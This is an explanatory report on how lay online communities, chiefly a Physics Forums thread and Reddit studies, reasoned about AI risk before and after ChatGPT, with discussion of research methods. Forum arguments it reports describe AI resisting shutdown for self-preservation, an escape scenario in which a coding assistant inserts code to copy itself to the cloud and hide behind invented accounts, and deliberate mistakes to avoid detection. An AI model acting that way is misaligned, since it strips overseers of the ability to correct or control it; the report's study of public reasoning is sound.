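# How lay online communities' reasoning about AI risk changed after chatbots became widespread

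## Background: the communities, the dates and the methods

A lay online community is a forum, subreddit or comment section whose members mostly do not work on artificial intelligence (AI) or on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Subreddits are the topical boards of Reddit, a very large discussion site where people write under pseudonyms and vote on one another's comments. Members of these communities argued about the dangers of AI for years before OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they still do. AI risk, as they discuss it, covers any serious harm someone expects from AI, from lost jobs to human extinction. Existential risk covers the most severe of these harms, which are extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

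Studies can easily show that these communities talked more about AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is harder to establish whether their reasoning about how AI would go wrong changed, or whether different people were talking. Few studies measure the same community in the same way before and after the release.

### Who counts as lay

People on most forums don't state their profession, so "lay" describes the forum, not each writer in it. For example, an engineer at an AI company can comment on a newspaper article.

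People with technical training, such as physicists and programmers, may also know nothing about AI safety, and the same is true of many people who work on AI itself. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Of these, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the argument that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. A third were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the true proportions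 may be higher.

*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) divided the ten subreddits with the most AI comments in its sample into "tech-centric" and "non-tech" groups. Comparing these groups is reasonable for the paper's purposes, but it does not compare specialists with lay people. The non-tech group includes r/slatestarcodex, where readers of the blog Slate Star Codex had been discussing existential risk from AI long before most people had heard of it, and the tech-centric group includes r/singularity, which is open to any enthusiast.

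### The dates that studies use

Four events serve as the usual dividing lines.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, the date that HISTORY.com's editors give in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free "research preview", so anyone curious could try it.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI announces GPT-4, a stronger model, which Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, described as available to paying users.
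- 22 March 2023: the date on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* puts the signing a week later, on 29 March.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announces a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include prominent AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

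The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the two public warnings all fell within six months. A study that splits its data at the end of November 2022 therefore counts any effects of GPT-4 and the warnings as effects of ChatGPT.

Reddit users also protested that spring over changes to what the company charged for its API, the interface through which outside apps reach its data. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of creative communities on the site, shows discussions of how to use AI tools falling from 3,148 to 2,052 between April and June 2023. A drop in discussion of AI during those months may reflect the dispute rather than anything to do with AI.

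Many samples contain nothing from before ChatGPT's release. The 33,912 comments that Qi and colleagues collected begin on the day it came out. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about "AI slop" (a dismissive name for low-quality machine-made content), begins on 1 January 2023. So does *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of r/teenagers, in which posts matching AI keywords rose from 0.43 per cent of all submissions in 2023–2025 to 1.08 per cent in the first seven months of 2026. It therefore can't show what teenagers thought in 2021. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) goes back to January 2019, but its main collection stops twelve days after GPT-4 came out.

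Search terms can create the same gap. Qi and colleagues searched for terms common since the launch, including "ChatGPT", "Midjourney" and "LLM". Anyone who searched Reddit comments from 2015 for the same terms would find little except those containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and would underestimate how much people had talked about thinking machines under other names.

### Six accounts of failure

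An account of failure is a person's explanation of how and why AI would cause harm. Experts have published many classifications in this area, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of them, lists the twenty most cited. Those mostly sort harms, while the six labels below sort explanations. The labels are a working classification for comparing lay arguments, not an established scale. The comments are invented.

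| Account | What goes wrong | Invented comment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-aware rebellion | A machine becomes conscious, forms its own wishes and turns on people | "The day it wakes up and sees how we treated it, good luck." |
| Literal obedience | A machine does exactly what someone told it to do, with disastrous results | "Ask it to end spam and it'll end email, then the people who send it." |
| Human misuse | People use AI as a weapon or a tool of fraud, propaganda or oppression | "I'm not scared of the robot. I'm scared of who owns it." |
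| Learned misbehaviour | AI picks up deceit or other vices from its training | "We fed it the whole internet and we're shocked that it lies?" |
| Reckless makers | Companies or states release dangerous AI because of profit or rivalry | "They know it isn't ready, but the other lot ship on Tuesday." |
| Gradual harm | Damage builds up through dependence, errors, lost work or lost trust | "No explosion. My kids just can't write a paragraph any more." |

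Comments often combine two or more of these. Someone who writes that a chatbot lies because a greedy company trained it on stolen arguments is citing both learned misbehaviour and reckless makers. Within two paragraphs, the pause letter likewise warns of propaganda, lost jobs, minds that might replace people and a race between laboratories.

Short comments are harder to code. "It won't let us pull the plug" could come from someone who imagines a machine that fears death, or equally from someone who understands instrumental convergence, in which even a system without consciousness has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then finish its task. If the writer gives no reason, the coder has to guess which is meant. A comment that calls the whole danger hype contains no account of failure, though it may use the same words as comments that do.

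### How researchers measure what people write

Most of the evidence comes from programs that sort or score text, with people checking a sample. A topic model groups texts by the words or meanings they share, without being given the topics beforehand. BERTopic, the one Qi and colleagues used, first turns each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups comments whose numbers are close together and picks out the words that are frequent in each group and rare elsewhere. A researcher reads those words and names the group. Qi and colleagues found 232 topics this way. The largest, with 1,488 comments, had keywords such as "consciousness", "brain" and "experience", and the researchers named it "Consciousness and Intelligence of AI".

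A topic model identifies what people discuss but not which side they take, so the 1,488 figure can't be read as a count of people worried about self-aware machines. In the comment that Qi and colleagues print to illustrate the topic, one user corrects another, saying that nobody has built a self-aware AI and that it may not be possible. Even one sentence can be both optimistic and pessimistic about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of spoken arguments about AI, quotes a speaker who thinks current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable. The study classifies that sentence as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety of present systems.

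Counting alarming words runs into the same difficulty, because a count can miss a change in whether AI is presented as the source of the danger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) tested for this change in news articles rather than forums. Two people read 400 sentences about AI that contained the language of danger, half from before ChatGPT and half from after, and marked whether AI was the source of the danger. They judged that it was in 35 and 31 per cent of the earlier sentences, and in 64 and 67.5 per cent of the later ones.

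BERTopic represents texts as lists of numbers called embeddings, which researchers also compare directly. They usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers could embed a forum's comments from 2019 and 2024 and check whether talk of AI has moved closer to "weapon" or to "colleague". Embeddings can also represent whole communities. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, placed 10,006 subreddits in a 150-dimensional space based on who comments where, without using the text. They built a political axis by averaging the difference between r/democrats and r/Conservative with the differences between nine similar pairs, then scored every other subreddit by its position along that axis.

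Statements can be close together in an embedding and still disagree, however. "AI will kill us all" and "AI will never kill us all" share nearly every word and would probably be placed near each other. Studying change also requires an embedding that lets communities move over time. Waller and Anderson gave each subreddit a single position for 2005 to 2018, and they point out that this assumes communities don't move.

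Sentiment scores look more like a measure of opinion. The simplest method uses a dictionary of good and bad words, adding 1 for each good word and subtracting 1 for each bad one. Qi and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT to label every comment positive, neutral or negative, then compared its labels with those of two researchers on 200 comments. ChatGPT reached an F1 score of 0.7, where 1 would mean no missed and no false labels. The two researchers did not fully agree with each other either, scoring 0.63 on kappa, a statistic where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

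The larger weakness is that a score has no object. "I'm terrified they'll ban this brilliant thing" is full of fear, and none of it is fear of AI. Nor does a negative score separate a person who expects extinction from a person whose chatbot botched a recipe. If such errors are equally common in both periods they may largely cancel out in a comparison. If people's jokes, slang and reasons for complaint changed after 2022, they will not. (A study of LessWrong, a specialist forum, uses a classifier of its own.)

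Surveys with good samples avoid the bias that comes from studying only people who choose to post. In an open question, such as "What are the greatest dangers of the next twenty years?", respondents answer in their own words and coders then sort the answers. Anyone who names AI has made an unprompted mention, which is fairly strong evidence that the subject was already on their mind. Not mentioning AI is weaker evidence that someone is unconcerned, because a respondent who writes "war and rent" might still say "very worried" when asked about AI directly, though the wording of direct questions causes its own problems. A one-word answer, "AI", also doesn't explain how the respondent thinks AI could go wrong.

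### A few people write most of the comments

Writing in online communities is less concentrated than the old rule of thumb that 90 per cent of members only read, 9 per cent contribute now and then, and 1 per cent write most of the content. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, found that in 2021 the busiest 20 per cent of Reddit's commenters wrote 84 per cent of the comments, while about half wrote only one in a month. For January 2015, Vuorio and Horne (2023), in *A lurking bias*, found that the top 1 per cent wrote a quarter of all comments and the top 10 per cent wrote 68 per cent. The pattern is similar in newspaper-style comment sections. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments on Naver News, a South Korean news site, and found that the top tenth of commenters wrote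 about half of them. These figures all exclude people who never comment.

The minority who post most also differ from other users. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes an experiment with 520 people in six private subreddits, where the heaviest commenters tended to be men with a strong interest in politics, and people who found the discussion toxic tended to stay silent. Vuorio and Horne found that heavy users wrote less negatively than light users about the two controversies they examined. AI forums vary in how much each person comments. In the sample that Qi and colleagues collected, 1,864 people wrote the 2,440 comments from r/technology, but only 249 people wrote the 1,227 from r/aiwars, a forum for arguing about AI, or about five each. One remedy is to count people instead of posts, as Miyazaki and colleagues did when they compared occupations on Twitter.

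The imbalance increases as a forum grows. Machado and colleagues fitted the number of comments C in a subreddit to its number of active commenters U with the formula C = U + 0.33 × U^1.27. This gives about three comments per person in a month with 1,000 commenters and about five with 10,000, and core members write a disproportionate share of the extra comments. A forum's discussion may therefore change simply because ChatGPT brought in more commenters.

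### The composition effect

A forum's average view can also change because different people are taking part, which is called a composition effect. Suppose a forum has 100 members who rate their worry about AI at 3 out of 10 on average. A chatbot makes the news, and 100 new people join, with an average of 7. The forum's average rises to 5, although no old member has changed their mind. If the newcomers also post three times as often as the old members, the average across comments is 6.

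An influx of new members can hide a change in existing members' views, or make it look as though their views changed when they didn't. For example, if the average worry among 100 existing members rises from 3 to 4 while 100 newcomers join with an average of 2, the forum's average stays at 3.

Studies of Reddit on other subjects have found both effects of new arrivals and changes among existing users. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) found that the average comment became about 14 per cent shorter between 2008 and 2014, although comments by people who had joined in 2008 became about 16 per cent longer. The overall average fell because later arrivals wrote shorter comments and were far more numerous. Waller and Anderson found that the share of political comments made in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8 per cent in January 2015 to 24.8 per cent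 in November 2016. New and newly political users wrote 38 per cent of the political comments in 2016, and without their more extreme starting point, polarisation would have risen less than half as much that year. Existing users also shifted somewhat over the same period.

Waller and Anderson could separate changes in existing users from the arrival of new ones because they had every account's public comment history and could group people by the year they first took part. A study of AI talk would need to follow the same accounts before and after November 2022, or at least separate old members from new ones. A forum-wide average can't show whether a rise in worry after ChatGPT came from people changing their minds or from a change in who was posting.

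## A Physics Forums thread on fearing AI, from before ChatGPT

Physics Forums is a discussion site for students, engineers, scientists and others interested in science. In or shortly before 2022, a member started a thread titled *Fearing AI*, with the subtitle "Possibility of Sentient Self-Autonomous Robots". The member suggested that people fear AI because it may reflect their own worst nature, and asked how sentient robots will think when they arrive. More than 560 replies followed, from before ChatGPT's release to well after it, so the thread allows an unusual comparison of the two periods within a single discussion of the same opening question.

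A member on the second page writes of "here and now in 2022". On the fourth, someone shares OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as a curiosity, more funny than threatening, and nobody mentions ChatGPT. These pages most likely date from spring 2022, since OpenAI announced a much better version of DALL-E that April. Members discuss ChatGPT throughout the ninth page, including its plug-ins, which OpenAI announced in March 2023 and which let the chatbot act on other websites. They also discuss an interview that Elon Musk gave to the television host Tucker Carlson that April. By then, GPT-4 and the pause letter were out.

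A thread like this can show that people were making an argument in 2022 and how others answered it, but not how common the argument was, even on Physics Forums. Members on the fourth page quote one another constantly, and all the remarks they quote come from eight accounts. At least six accounts from the 2022 pages were still posting after ChatGPT came out, which reduces the risk that a change in the arguments only reflects a change in who was posting, but doesn't remove it.

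The opening question also shapes the replies, because anyone who answers it has to address sentience. An undated poll elsewhere on Physics Forums is instead about whether AI will bring human extinction or space colonisation. The rules seem to have tightened over time. On the second page, a moderator reminds members that they are in the science fiction forum, where demands for supporting articles are off topic. By post 549, a member is quoting a warning that personal speculation is "off limits here".

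### Cutting the power

Early in the thread, members offer the common reassurance that somebody can always cut the power. On the second page, one of them complains that films give computers access to all the world's data and leave people helpless because it would make "a boring story" if the IT guy unplugged the wifi. The reply is that companies already own the data and use AI to process it, and that an AI has probably just chosen an advert based on this comment. This shifts the argument to whether anyone would want to cut the power.

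Someone quoted on the fourth page gives a different answer, asking what if the AI is "smart enough to realize that without energy oblivion awaits". This is instrumental convergence in everyday words. Further down, a member posts a newspaper's warning that a self-improving AI would be impossible to switch off. The member had put such a machine in a novel but doubts that one could exist, because it would need to be able to move onto any other computer and raise its own intelligence without limit.

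An AI could be dangerous without meeting all the novelist's conditions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, said in remarks MIT Sloan reported that year, "These digital intelligences, when a piece of hardware dies, they don't die." A copy can run on any other hardware that executes the same instructions, so an AI would need only one suitable computer, not every computer in the world. Data centres hold thousands of near-identical machines. Hinton did think an AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, so being able to cut the power has some value. But unplugging an AI only works if people notice the trouble in time, agree to act and know where all the copies are.

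### "Because it was programmed to"

On the fourth page, a member with more than half a century in software writes that "if a machine attacks people, it will be because it was programmed to." Someone objects that this contradicts what AI is. The engineer, who has worked on car radar, answers that if the devil bought that radar, he could steer cars at pedestrians using either neural networks or ordinary statistics, with much the same result. To build a machine that threatened humanity, the engineer argues, he would have to set it to try one robot design after another until it found one that could survive and replicate. He then asks, "So what part of this would you expect to happen by accident?"

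The best reply had come a few posts earlier. Another member wrote that AI "does what it has learned to do", and that people control it only through the experiences, rewards and punishments they give it, which they are not very good at expressing mathematically. On this view, nobody can simply reprogram a neural network. Examples on the second page include a program that taught itself to tell wolves from huskies by a method its makers had not expected, and self-driving cars that failed to brake for the side of a lorry stopped across the road. The member who raised the cars was bothered less by the crash than by what else the cars might fail to detect.

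Part of this dispute is about the word "programmed". Nobody wanted a car to hit a lorry, but engineers' choices led to the crash. The engineer is right if the claim is only that human decisions lie behind whatever a machine does, but wrong if it means that harm requires somebody who intended it, as the crash shows. The claim that AI can't be reprogrammed also goes too far, because developers can retrain a network. But they can't change one behaviour, as they might change one line of an ordinary program, and be sure that nothing else has changed.

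An early post in the thread had already supplied an even better counterexample, a video about a stamp-collecting AI. In this thought experiment, a machine programmed to get as many stamps as possible pursues them at everyone's expense, though nobody programmed it to attack. On the second page, a member independently came up with a more everyday version, in which a system running all of a city's traffic might shove things aside to keep the trains on time, and injure people.

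Other posters felt safe because AI systems were built for narrow tasks. One wrote that a robot built to learn basketball isn't going to decide that it wants to dabble in thermonuclear war. That was a fair description of most AI in 2022, but it is reassuring only while companies keep building machines for one job at a time.

### Whether danger needs a self

The engineer also called consciousness "a total red herring" and argued that a sense of self would make a machine dangerous, because it would give the machine something to preserve. In the engineer's view, animals evolved a sense of self because they had to survive, but a computer won't have one "unless it gets designed in". To support the idea that a self depends on how a system is wired, the engineer imagined covering a table top with pain and touch sensors and wiring them into your skull, and said you would soon feel about the table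 much as you feel about your own body.

Another member replied on the same page that evolution had no designer, and asked why AI couldn't evolve a self as well. The engineer answered that people would stop evil robots before they got started. The other member asked who would recognise one, pointing out that some murderers go unnoticed for years and that some people would welcome an evil AI or breed one on purpose.

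A third participant dropped the premise, asking, "Will they be self aware? Does it matter?" This member mainly feared uncontrollable growth, like a strain of space cockroaches that eats everything on Earth in a week, and said it could start with a researcher trying something just to see what would happen.

The engineer might have answered that cockroaches do want to survive. The stamp collector doesn't, but instrumental convergence still applies to it, because that requires only a goal and some ability to plan. A consciousness researcher who had signed the pause letter argued similarly in Scientific American in 2023 that AI may be dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

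### The people who own the machines

Some members thought this discussion missed the point, because people using AI were more dangerous than any AI out of control. Early posts mentioned propaganda and weapons. On the second page, someone raised deepfakes, citing a study in which 78 per cent of participants couldn't pick out the fake video even after hearing that there was one. Someone replied that propaganda has always become more devious and the public has always grown more savvy in response, so deepfakes were one more step and "not a sea change", but qualified this with "I hope."

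An undated reply in *Should we be afraid of Artificial Intelligence?*, a thread on Philosophy Now magazine's forum, combines the two positions. The poster says that machines do what they are told and that "there is a thing called a power plug", and that we need to fear instead the people and organisations that use machines to make decisions about our lives.

The fourth page of *Fearing AI* ends with an argument over whether greed would outweigh caution. One member thought the whole world would never agree to hold back a technology that promised vast wealth and military power, given that people already poison themselves with chemicals in plastics to make a little more money. Another, less gloomy, argued that people could build lesser versions of these horrors today but mostly don't, and that the next Hitler would hesitate to build a world-destroying AI that might turn on him. "What a nasty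 programming bug!" wrote the engineer, who suspected that the designers would be the ones to turn on him. The gloomier member had the last word on the page, arguing that there might be a thousand would-be Hitlers, and that sooner or later one of them would lose control, or the well-meaning people building AI armies to stop them would make a mistake. This is a good reply because it shows that misuse can cause loss of control, so the two are not rival theories.

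Members are almost as critical of companies. Early posts describe AI as a legal loophole for firms, and on the fourth page a member lists why a certain kind of employer would like it: software is cheap, doesn't unionise and never talks back, and when it fails, as when face recognition puts the wrong person in jail, that is "likely to be someone else's problem". Firms can't always avoid liability this way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Someone jailed because of a bad face-recognition match has a harder time getting redress than that passenger did.

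One of the 2022 arguments is a plot for a horror story. A society comes to depend on an AI whose decisions are often hard to understand but always work out in the end. People learn to trust it even when its decisions hurt them. Then it starts making mistakes, and nobody realises until it is too late. This could happen without the AI being malicious or conscious, but only if its errors stay hidden, so the argument fits some uses of AI better than others. A self-driving car's failure to detect lorries becomes obvious within seconds, while bad advice on running an economy could go unnoticed for years.

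### Old stories and borrowed theory

The thread therefore contained most of the six accounts of failure before ChatGPT. Members discussed self-aware rebellion, often to argue against it. The stamp and train examples illustrated literal obedience, and some members argued that the danger lay in human misuse, reckless makers or gradual harm. The thread only partly covered learned misbehaviour. Members knew that AI learns things nobody chose to teach it, but their examples were mostly failures of perception, such as the lorry. One member suggested that a machine might come to act with greed or envy if its training rewarded such behaviour.

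Members explained these ideas using books and films they knew. The early posts mention HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, along with the novel *Robopocalypse* and the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick. They also mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, who both wrote well-known books on advanced AI. Members were often rude about the fiction. One compared the all-knowing computer to the giant radioactive bugs of 1950s cinema. Another argued that the danger depends on what an AI controls, contrasting a train timetable with Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, which has nuclear weapons.

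On the second page, members also argued about Roko's basilisk, an idea from the specialist forum LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. One member listed three premises the argument depends on, including that the AI could somehow know what you did in 2022, and gave reasons to doubt each. Specialist ideas had therefore reached this forum before chatbots made the subject popular.

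### The same thread after ChatGPT

"ChatGPT seems conscious to me," a member had written by the top of the ninth page, and in much of what follows, others try to change that member's mind. Members were still discussing sentience, but now in relation to a specific product. One opponent compared the chatbot to ELIZA, an early conversation program, which the member said had fooled psychologists in the 1980s by playing a paranoid patient. (ELIZA dates from the 1960s and imitated a therapist; the paranoid patient was a later program, PARRY.) Another compared people who heard a mind in ChatGPT to someone in a tunnel who mistakes an echo for company. This member thought giving too much credit to "a glorified search engine" was a far bigger danger than AI taking over the world. What had been a horror story in 2022 was now a complaint about something people were already doing.

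One member proposed a more inventive version of the off switch, a separate circuit in each robot that cuts the power or fries the processor when somebody says an unusual word. If your robotic mower starts to destroy the house, you shout "pomegranate". In the most careful treatment of the subject in these pages, another member replied that such a switch may suit a mower, which won't try to stay on. For anything complicated, the designer has to foresee the ways it could go wrong, and the list soon becomes unmanageable. Worse, killing the controller of a nuclear power plant also removes the means of bringing the plant back to safety. Someone else imagined a passenger at 80,000 feet setting off the switch by asking the cabin crew for pomegranate tea.

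The "only if programmed to" argument also persisted. In posts 541 to 570, a member insists that ChatGPT, like an obedient soldier, makes no decisions because it only compares its input with its memory and returns what matches. This is inaccurate, since a language model composes text from patterns it learned in training rather than looking up a stored answer. The member also says that we understand how our AI systems work. A participant in 2022 had pointed out, more accurately, that even leading theorists lacked a satisfactory explanation of simple neural networks.

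Two arguments on the ninth page do look new compared with the 2022 pages quoted here. In one, a member who had read about someone's experiment in giving an AI a harmful task worried that the account of it was now on the internet and would end up in the training data for future bots. This is much closer to learned misbehaviour than the lorry example was.

The other is a detailed escape scenario. An AI helping people write software could slip in pieces of code that upload it to the cloud, then hide there behind accounts in the names of invented people and companies. "No sentience is required," the writer adds, and cites Tegmark on how an AI might manipulate humans into doing its bidding. The same writer had named deepfakes as a danger in 2022, but may have had larger fears all along, since that earlier post said "at least in the near term". Another writer's views barely changed. In 2022 they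 held that humans using AI were the greater danger, and in 2023 they still thought that a machine would want to preserve itself only if someone hardwired the desire.

One member raised an odd objection to the escape story, arguing that an AI without consciousness could not make deliberate mistakes and so would stand out like a pupil who gets top marks in every exam. Poker programs had already disproved this by bluffing professionals out of their money. A program doesn't need to be conscious to learn that looking weak can be useful.

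Members also argued about plug-ins. One posted a *WIRED* article in which Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned that connecting chatbots to the internet would let them take actions. Another member replied, "How exactly do you go from barely making dinner reservations to making bombs?" and complained that people confuse software with robots. Hendrycks had expressly said that ChatGPT wouldn't build bombs of its own volition. Software and robots are different, but the difference gives less protection than the member supposed, because software that can send messages and spend money can get people to do the physical work.

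Using the chatbot also gave sceptics a new kind of evidence, personal experience, which nobody could have had with the sentient robots of the opening post. One sceptic had asked ChatGPT for help with programming, found that it couldn't do the job and concluded that "we're 'safe' for now". The same writer noted that Bing's chatbot needed a fresh start every ten queries or so, and rated it below the family cat.

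### Later threads on the forum

Physics Forums members later argued about AI in threads about other questions. In *With ChatGPT, is the college essay dead?*, from soon after the chatbot's release, one worry is that students will use it for first drafts and become a generation of editors who have lost their creativity. That worry is about gradual harm, but this is to be expected in a thread about essays.

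The thread *Is AI Overhyped?* had more than 400 replies by about June 2025, a date inferred from the news its members were sharing. One member accuses "doomsters" of writing as if humans were bystanders, when humans are still deciding how to use AI. Another replies to a scientist who held that computers will never match human intelligence because they can't be conscious. This member asks what happens if the scientist is wrong, and says that a complex, self-adapting system could acquire a motive for self-preservation that nobody designed, without anything like biological consciousness. The engineer in the 2022 thread had treated that possibility as close to absurd. A third participant adds that a safety analysis should not assume the scientist is right.

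Two members of the same discussion reacted differently to a report that mathematicians had met to devise problems an AI model couldn't solve, and that its ability had astonished them. One member, who had scientific training, found the report "sobering, nay, even alarming". The other asked why it was alarming, when this was the whole purpose of building AI.

The idea of a self-aware AI rebelling was still under discussion at the end of 2025. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), the member who had found ChatGPT conscious in 2023 complained of meeting "over and over again" the belief that a conscious AI will kill or enslave people. The member argued that evolution can reward killing and enslaving in animals, but that a machine would adopt these strategies only if it faced similar incentives and had the power to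 act on them. A few weeks or months later, the discussion turned to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and to a paper claiming that general intelligence had already arrived. Some members objected that current systems form no goals of their own. One replied that this was a catch-22, because people are too afraid of letting AI run loose to ever give it the chance.

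## Reddit discussions of AI from 2005 to 2026

Unlike a single thread, Reddit has enough posts for quantitative research, and some samples go back to 2005, the year the site opened. But only two of the five studies that come closest to showing how Reddit's discussion of AI changed include posts from before ChatGPT's release. *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (Yang, Han and Diesner, 2025) covers AI subreddits from 2005 to early 2023. *AI as a threat?* (Ton, 2025) covers the forums of 72 occupations from 2009 to 2024.

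The other three studies begin on the day of the release or later. One compares three separate months between December 2022 and January 2024, so it can show how discussions changed after the release but not how they differed from earlier ones. The remaining two each cover a single period, one the first six months after the release and the other early 2026.

### Old topics that came back

Yang and colleagues ran a topic model on 26 subreddits about AI and sorted the topics into four types by how interest in them rose and fell. Self-driving was "vanishing", and the Metaverse, a virtual world that Facebook's owner began promoting heavily in 2021, was "ephemeral". "Workplace replacement" was "emerging", and "Civilization and AI" was "resurgent".

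In the ordinary sense of these labels, an emerging topic grows late in the period without an earlier peak, and a resurgent topic was popular, faded and then recovered. Members of these subreddits had therefore discussed AI and civilisation before and were returning to the subject, while the replacement of workers became prominent only towards the end. If ChatGPT had introduced them to the idea that AI might transform or wreck civilisation, that topic should have been emerging too. Their earlier interest in the topic fits the Physics Forums thread, where members had argued about most of the six accounts of failure by spring 2022.

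The researchers also measured how people discussed each topic, using dispersion, depth and controversiality. In studies of online threads, depth usually means the length of reply chains, and dispersion means how widely a discussion branches. Reddit marks a comment as controversial when it attracts many votes both up and down. Discussions of vanishing and ephemeral topics lacked all three. Most emerging and resurgent topics, including jobs and civilisation, were associated with at least one. People seem to have shared news about the Metaverse but argued with one another about jobs.

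The data stop in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and a topic that was growing at that point may have started growing well before ChatGPT's release. Image generators such as DALL-E had already set off arguments about artists' livelihoods in 2022. The topic names are also weak evidence of how people reasoned. "Civilization and AI" could cover posts about a machine uprising, a dictator with perfect surveillance, or a future without work that the writer welcomes.

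Savela, Pellert and colleagues (2025), in *Affective, cognitive, and contextual cues in Reddit posts on artificial intelligence*, analysed 455,634 Reddit posts that mentioned AI between 2005 and 2018. The language was generally more analytical than emotional, and other users were more likely to respond to analytical posts than to emotional ones. The posts therefore don't show a widespread panic about AI that chatbots could later have calmed. However, the sample ends four years before ChatGPT, and its scores can't be directly compared with those of later studies that used different tools.

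### Forums for people's own jobs

The forums that Ton studied are closer to lay communities than subreddits about AI are, since their members come for their occupation rather than for AI. The occupations range from actuaries to firefighters and differ in pay, skills, required degrees and exposure to AI.

Many people in these forums worried about losing their jobs to AI. They also increasingly wrote about using it, and many said they were willing to adapt. People in occupations that relied heavily on mathematics and problem-solving worried less about displacement, which is a little surprising given how good AI has since become at mathematics. People in teaching and sales talked more about what they could do with AI. The posts show how exposed people felt, which may differ from their actual risk of displacement.

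To estimate what ChatGPT's release did to these discussions, Ton used the synthetic control method. Economists developed it for events that strike one place or group when no single other group is similar enough to serve as a comparison. The researcher builds a comparison out of several groups instead. Suppose Y₁ₜ is the share of posts in a copywriters' forum that express fear of AI in month t, and Yⱼₜ is the same share in another forum, j. The researcher gives each comparison forum a weight wⱼ. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. The weights are the ones that make the weighted average, Σ wⱼYⱼₜ, follow the copywriters' forum as closely as possible in the months before the release. The estimated effect in any later month is then:

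effect in month t = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

In an invented example, a blend of 60 per cent plumbers' forum and 40 per cent firefighters' forum closely matches the copywriters' forum until November 2022, with fear of AI in about 2 per cent of posts. By the following summer, fear appears in 9 per cent of posts among the copywriters and 3 per cent in the blend. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points, not 7, because the method assumes that fear among copywriters would have risen by one point anyway, as it did in the blend. Researchers usually check such a result by repeating the analysis as if the event had affected each comparison group in turn. If the plumbers' forum shows a gap just as large, the 6 points may be noise.

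The method works best when the comparison groups were unaffected by the event, but ChatGPT's release affected everyone. If news of the release also made plumbers more worried about AI, the blend rises and the estimate for copywriters is too low. The method can therefore estimate only the extra effect on more exposed occupations here, not the whole effect on everyone. It also can't separate the release from anything else that affected copywriters more than plumbers in the same months, such as GPT-4 or a round of media redundancies.

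Ton concludes that the release affected how people perceived AI. Perception includes enthusiasm as well as apprehension, so this doesn't mean that fear increased.

*In GPT we trust* (Fodor and Boncz, 2026), another study with data from before and after 2022, found that the mood improved. It used language models to score sentiment and emotion in more than ten years of Reddit discussions about AI and the labour market. Users had mixed feelings throughout, including fear, anger and disgust about lost jobs, economic instability and social change. After ChatGPT came out, they expressed more surprise and optimism, and discussion moved from complete automation towards augmentation, in which AI helps workers instead of replacing them. They were still discussing gradual harm, one of the six accounts, but a milder version of it.

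Fodor and Boncz also say that influencers and sensational media fuelled the negative emotions. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the economy and business* (Boncz, 2026), a dissertation that reprints the study, lists "politics and influencers" as one of four broad groups into which the researchers sorted their 23 topics. This is good evidence that people talked about influencers, but it isn't evidence that influencers made them afraid, because people who are already afraid also share alarming videos.

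The long record also shows that Redditors had been discussing AI and jobs for years, although Yang and colleagues describe workplace replacement as an emerging topic. The earlier discussions may have taken place mostly outside the AI subreddits, or been too few to stand out there.

Even the improvement after 2022 may have begun before ChatGPT. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) examined EJMR, an anonymous forum where economists gossip about jobs. For each year, the study estimated how attitudes in a post varied with how much the post was about AI, and compared the result with 2012. At first, talk about AI became less open, less curious and more hostile each year. Openness began to recover in 2018 and curiosity in 2021, and both were relatively high in 2023 and 2024. EJMR is not representative of economists, let alone the wider public. But a researcher who compared only the forum's averages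 before and after November 2022 could easily have credited ChatGPT with a recovery that was already under way.

*ECHO*, a Princeton project, has far more data than any of these studies, with 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments from 20 subreddits for creative workers, professionals and educators, all written after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used a language model to help pick out anecdotes about AI at work, and found people using AI tools or moving into new roles as well as people losing jobs. Forums like these probably make AI's effects on workers look better than they are, because people who adapted have more reason to keep posting than, say, an illustrator who gave up and retrained as a nurse.

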